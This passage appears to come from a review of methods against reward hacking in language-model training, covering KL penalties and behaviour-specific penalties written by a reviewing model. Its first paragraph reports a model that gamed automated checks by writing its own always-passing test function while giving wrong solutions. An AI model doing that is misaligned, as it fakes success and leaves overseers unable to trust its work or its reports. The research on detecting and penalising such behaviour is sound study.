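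Models can also exploit rewards based on automated checks. In the coding experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned to write its own test function that always passed. In 49.8% of its responses, it did this while giving a wrong solution. A strong enough KL penalty suppressed this behavior, but it also kept accuracy within three points of the untrained model's, so most of the benefit of training was lost.

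When a checker accepts both honest solutions and tricks, the penalty pulls the model toward the starting model's mixture of the two, so whether it helps depends on that mixture. In some experiments in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training made tricks much more common than in the starting model's mixture, so a penalty would help. In others, training made tricks rarer, and a penalty with a weight of 0.3 undid that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

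Baldo and colleagues penalise particular behaviours instead of distance from the starting model. During training, a language model periodically reviews the responses for undesirable behaviours that the reward model seems to score highly, and writes a specific penalty for each. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training and gave better results on outside tests than the reward model alone. These penalties let the trained model move far from its starting point in useful ways, but they work only against behaviours that the reviewing model detects.
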